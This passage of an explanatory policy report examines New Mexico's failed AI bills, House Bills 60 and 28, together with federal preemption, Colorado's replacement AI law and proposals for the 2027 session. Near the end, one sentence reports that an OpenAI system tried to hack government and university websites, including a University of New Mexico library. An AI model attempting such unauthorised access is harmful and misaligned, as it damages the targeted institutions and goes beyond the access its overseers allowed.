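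Other critics thought the bill demanded too little. The Higher Education Department warned that investigators might find discrimination but be unable to learn how a black-box system had reached its conclusion. Melanie Moses, the computer scientist who advised lawmakers in 2024, said that models nobody can explain should not be used for high-stakes decisions, according to News From The States, but House Bill 60 does not ban that use.

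The bill also keeps the trade-secret exemption that Moses had argued against. The substitute improved it slightly by requiring a company that withholds information to tell everyone affected, give its basis and hand over the rest. But the exemption applies even to documents that the Department of Justice requests. If the developer claimed that the factors behind its scores were a trade secret, the woman in Albuquerque might learn only that her score was low. Under the bill, she could contest that claim only by complaining to the state or going to court.

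## Why does Chandler want states to act before Congress, and why did she narrow her bill?

On July 29, 2025, four months after House Bill 60 died, Chandler argued publicly that states should not wait for Congress. She was speaking in Los Alamos at a meeting of the interim Science, Technology and Telecommunications Committee, which debated whether New Mexico should regulate AI at all. According to DeDios, in *Lawmakers debate how, and if, to regulate AI*, Chandler said that legislators have to look after residents' health and safety, which includes regulating AI. She said the state would ideally rely on the federal government, but she didn't think that was likely. "In the absence of federal regulation," she said, the legislature had been "acting very proactively".

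That last remark was somewhat overstated. The legislature had required disclaimers on deceptive AI-generated political ads in 2024, but House Bill 184 and House Bill 60 had both failed.

Chandler's argument for state power is modest. Most of her reason for acting would disappear if Congress passed adequate protections, since she did not say that New Mexico would write better rules. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, makes a stronger claim in an Albuquerque Journal column, writing that federal inaction and corporate irresponsibility leave the state with "both the authority and the obligation to act".

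### Senator Soules's alternative

The objections at the hearing came from Senator William Soules, a fellow Democrat from Doña Ana County. Chandler had an answer when he asked whether regulating AI was the federal government's job, but his other objection was harder to answer. He said AI changes so quickly that lawmakers who put everything into "a super long technical bill" are "likely to get so many things wrong". He recommended funding an agency that could monitor AI, enforce the law and adapt.

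House Bill 60 partly did this. It required the state Department of Justice to issue rules by January 2027, and those rules could have required bias tests and been updated as software changed. But an agency can't rewrite a statute, so if the exemption for anti-fraud tools had turned out to be a loophole, only the legislature could have closed it. The list of seventeen exempt technologies would probably have gone out of date fastest, because it names kinds of product. A duty to explain a refusal should last much longer, since it applies whatever software the landlord uses.

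The bill also lacked the money that Soules wanted. But money and an agency would not have been enough, because an agency needs a law that defines whom it can regulate and for what. The New York City agency in charge of the city's hiring law missed most of the problems in the audits it reviewed. The best answer to Soules would have been a short statute with lasting duties, the power to make rules and a budget to enforce them.

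### The patchwork objection

Businesses had a different reason for wanting states to hold back. In the US Chamber of Commerce's letter against House Bill 60, Richards warned of a "growing patchwork of State AI laws" and said that some small companies were already avoiding AI because of legal worries. William Chanes Martinez, counsel to the State Privacy and Security Coalition, made a similar case to New Mexico legislators in October 2025. His coalition represents more than 30 companies and six trade associations in industries from retail to health care. He said that states disagree about what counts as AI, which systems are high-risk and who is responsible for the results. He wanted New Mexico to pass a general data privacy law and set up an AI working group before regulating AI.

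If states pass different laws, a company that sells a tenant-screening program in ten of them could need ten versions of its notices and documents, and the expense would be hardest on small developers.

But the best reply to the patchwork objection comes from Chanes Martinez's own testimony. He said that eighteen states have passed comprehensive privacy laws based on one framework, without a federal law requiring it. Together those laws protect more than 100 million people. If states can copy each other on privacy, they can do it on AI. He also noted that Colorado's law and bills in Virginia, Nevada and New York all divided duties between developers and deployers, as House Bill 60 did. The risk of a patchwork is therefore a better reason for states to copy each other's laws than to wait for Congress. Chandler largely copied Colorado's, although her private right of action was a significant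 departure.

### Federal preemption

A valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can expressly preempt state law, or a court can find that the two laws conflict. Congress can also block state rules without putting any protections in their place. Chandler didn't address that possibility in her July argument, though Congress had just considered it.

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to President Trump's budget bill. Torrez and 39 other attorneys general signed a letter against it, according to Source New Mexico's *New Mexico AG opposes U.S. House GOP efforts to restrict state laws* (2025). Senate Republicans shortened the ban to five years and added exceptions, but the Senate then voted 99–1 to remove it. On July 4 Trump signed the bill without the ban. If the ban had survived, New Mexico probably could not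 have enforced a law like House Bill 60.

In December 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14365. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, but this one directed the federal Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told other agencies to put pressure on states. Jeff Lopez, who runs New Mexico's broadband office, explained the order to a legislative committee chaired by Chandler in August 2026. His slides, Lopez (2026), in *Policy Approaches and Risk Management for Artificial Intelligence*, identify two consequences:

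- New Mexico was waiting for federal guidance on $280 million of broadband money. The order seeks to withhold this kind of funding from states whose AI laws the administration considers too burdensome.
- In June 2026 the Federal Trade Commission issued a policy statement on state laws that require changes to accurate AI outputs, and how these can conflict with federal consumer protection law.

A developer might have used the commission's theory against House Bill 60 by arguing that the only way to avoid discrimination was to change accurate scores. That argument would fail for the hypothetical rental program, because its scores for immigrants were wrong and correcting them would make it more accurate. The argument would be harder to dismiss where accurate scores still led to unequal results. A court would have to decide, since the commission's policy statement is not a law.

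As of that August briefing, Congress had not preempted state AI laws. In September, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not do so quickly. One bipartisan bill introduced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. That power would not help a tenant with an unfair screening score, so Chandler's reason for state action would remain.

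### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's AI Act, the model for House Bill 60, never took effect. Lawmakers delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026, and it then faced a legal challenge, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. The new law starts on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

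The replacement covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. It keeps requirements for transparency and documentation and gives consumers certain rights. But it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that companies no longer have to conduct impact assessments. Colorado's attorney general must write rules on the disclosures by the day the law takes effect, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

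Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator behind both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" and said he was "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

Soules could reasonably cite Colorado's law as a long technical law that its own supporters had to rewrite, but changes in AI did not make it obsolete. Polis was already worried about its complexity when he signed it in 2024. The law never took effect, so nobody found out whether its assessments would have reduced discrimination.

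Colorado's repeal also weakens the reply to the objection that state laws would create a patchwork of rules. If House Bill 60 had passed, New Mexico would have been preparing to enforce duties that Colorado had just dropped.

### Did "Big Tech" defeat House Bill 60?

Chandler had decided to narrow her bill months before Colorado replaced its law. On December 1, 2025, she and Representative Linda Serrato moderated a panel at an AI summit in Albuquerque. Afterwards, Chandler told a reporter that House Bill 60 had been a large bill on algorithms and that "the forces were out" to "squash" it (KANW, *New Mexico lawmakers plan push for AI regulation*, 2025). She later said she meant "Big Tech".

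Industry groups opposed the bill, and the committee made one of the changes the payments industry had requested. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have pushed other states to write chatbot rules that exempt some of their key products. That makes Chandler's account more plausible, but it isn't evidence about New Mexico in 2025.

It is much less clear that lobbying killed the bill. The bill passed two committees after the Chamber wrote its letter, then stalled in the House, where Democrats had a large majority. If lobbyists stopped it there, they must have persuaded some Democrats or the leaders who controlled the calendar, but Chandler has not publicly named any.

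The opposition was also broader than "Big Tech." The Chamber represents many kinds of business, and several state agencies had raised concerns. The bill was not Chandler's first priority for the session.

At the summit, Virginia lawmaker Michelle Lopes Maldonado gave a different reason for the failure of her own efforts at comprehensive regulation, saying there was "just too much gap between comfort levels, understanding, etc". Virginia's legislature passed a broad AI bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it, partly because of the burden on small firms, according to Chanes Martinez's testimony.

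Lobbying probably contributed to House Bill 60's defeat, but the public evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause. Chandler evidently thought the lobbying mattered, because she promised a pared-down bill focused on transparency. Chelsea Canada of the National Conference of State Legislatures told the summit that few states had passed comprehensive laws and many were choosing narrower ones.

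### House Bill 28

Chandler was the only sponsor of her new bill, the New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 28* (2026), which she filed in January 2026. It has six sections, compared with fifteen in House Bill 60, and covers the same seven kinds of decision.

| Provision | House Bill 60, February 2025 substitute | House Bill 28, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes, including the developer's name or other details that identify the system |
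| Reasons after a refusal | Yes | Yes, including the facts about the person that mattered most |
| Appeal to a human | Only if technically feasible | Yes, without that condition |
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Developer documentation | Yes | No |
| Risk policy and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Rules from the Department of Justice | Yes | No |
| Private right of action | Yes | Yes |
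| Trade-secret exemption | Yes | None stated |
| Rules for companion chatbots | None specific to them | Yes |

Parts of this would have been an improvement for the woman in Albuquerque. Her landlord would have had to tell her which screening program it used and, after refusing her, that her short credit history had counted against her. She would also have had the right to appeal to a human being.

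But House Bill 28 would not have required the developer or the landlord to check whether the program rejected immigrants unfairly, and the word "discrimination" does not appear in the bill. This was a major concession, because Chandler had promoted House Bill 60 for its testing. An appeal can reverse one applicant's rejection while the faulty program goes on rejecting others, including those who never appeal.

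Dropping the duty of care made the bill harder to attack under the federal theory about accurate outputs, because a landlord can explain a score and hear an appeal without changing the program. The bill was also simpler, which partly addressed Soules's complaint, but it left out the rulemaking power that would have let the state adapt it.

Chandler did not give industry everything it wanted. The bill kept the private right of action and still covered an AI score that was only a "partial basis" for a decision. It also returned to a broad definition of AI, close to the international one Maldonado had recommended at the summit. Chanes Martinez had criticised similar definitions in other states because they might cover a spell-checker. That criticism matters little here because the decision provisions apply only when a system makes or contributes to a consequential decision.

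The new part of the bill dealt with companion chatbots, which are designed to maintain a long-term, emotionally engaging relationship with a user. Chandler had said at the summit that people, "especially young people", need reminding that they are talking to a machine. The bill would require chatbots to disclose this at the start of every session. In text conversations the notice would stay on the screen, and in other conversations it would reappear at least every thirty minutes for at least thirty seconds. A chatbot also couldn't claim to be human or misrepresent its professional certifications, for example by posing as a licensed therapist.

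These protections are sensible but limited. At the July hearing, the computer scientist Cris Moore had raised cases of chatbots encouraging suicide, the Los Alamos Daily Post reported. A user at risk of suicide may already know that the chatbot is a machine, and House Bill 28 had no rule for what a chatbot must do when someone talks about suicide.

The bill also needed more drafting. It let people sue developers but gave developers of decision-making systems no duties to violate. One heading referred to an "opportunity to cure", a chance for companies to fix violations, but the text beneath it provided none. The bill's definition of a consumer covered only people "for whom consequential decisions are made", which makes little sense for someone chatting with a companion. A court might have read that definition generously, and the Unfair Practices Act might have offered another way to sue.

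No committee considered the bill. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act* (2026) shows that Chandler filed it on January 5 and that the House marked it "Not Printed" and postponed it indefinitely on January 21, the second day of the session.

House Bill 28 almost certainly failed for procedural reasons. In even-numbered years, New Mexico's legislature meets for no more than 30 days and can consider only budget and revenue bills, bills the governor vetoed after the previous session, and subjects the governor adds by special message. Niparko (2026) explains these limits in *AI Regulation in 2026* and lists a bill on deepfake images that failed in the same way. House Bill 28 raised and spent no money, so it needed a message from Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham and evidently did not get one. Its failure is therefore not evidence of whether legislators would have supported it.

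Chandler had chaired the House Judiciary Committee the year before, so she would have known these rules. She may have hoped for a message from the governor, or wanted a draft in circulation before the longer session in 2027. The bill never became law, but Lopez's slides from August 2026 use its definition of AI as an example of "state law".

### The 2027 session

The next session starts in January 2027 and lasts 60 days, without those limits on subject matter. In July 2025, most members of the interim committee said they would work on an AI plan for that session, DeDios reported. Deb Haaland, a Democrat, will be governor by then.

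Chandler remains involved in the subject as chair of the interim Courts, Corrections and Justice Committee. The New Mexico Legislature's *Work Plan* (2026) includes AI among its topics for the year. At the committee's August meeting, two judges discussed statewide guidelines for using AI in court, according to KANW's *New Mexico judges working on statewide guidelines for artificial intelligence use* (2026). No public statement of what Chandler plans to introduce in 2027 has been found.

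Other people have led the state's more recent proposals. In January 2026 Torrez and Serrato announced a bill with new penalties for unauthorised uses of AI, after police arrested a New Mexico man for using it to make child sexual abuse material, as KUNM's *New legislation backed by NM Attorney General would create new penalties* (2026) reported. In September, news emerged that an OpenAI system had tried to hack government and university websites, including a digital library at the University of New Mexico, according to KUNM's *FRI* (2026). A week later, Torrez and a Santa Fe lawmaker proposed AI safety measures, as Searchlight New Mexico's *AG, Santa Fe lawmaker pitch AI safety measures after UNM breach* (2026) reported. There is no sign that Chandler took part.

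Neither of her bills would have covered that incident, because the system was trying to access a restricted record, not making a decision about someone's job or home. If she brings back a bill on consequential decisions, it will compete for attention with proposals like these. Gentin and Bates (2026) reported in December, in *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*, that lawmakers are also working on a moratorium on data centers and the rules that would follow it.
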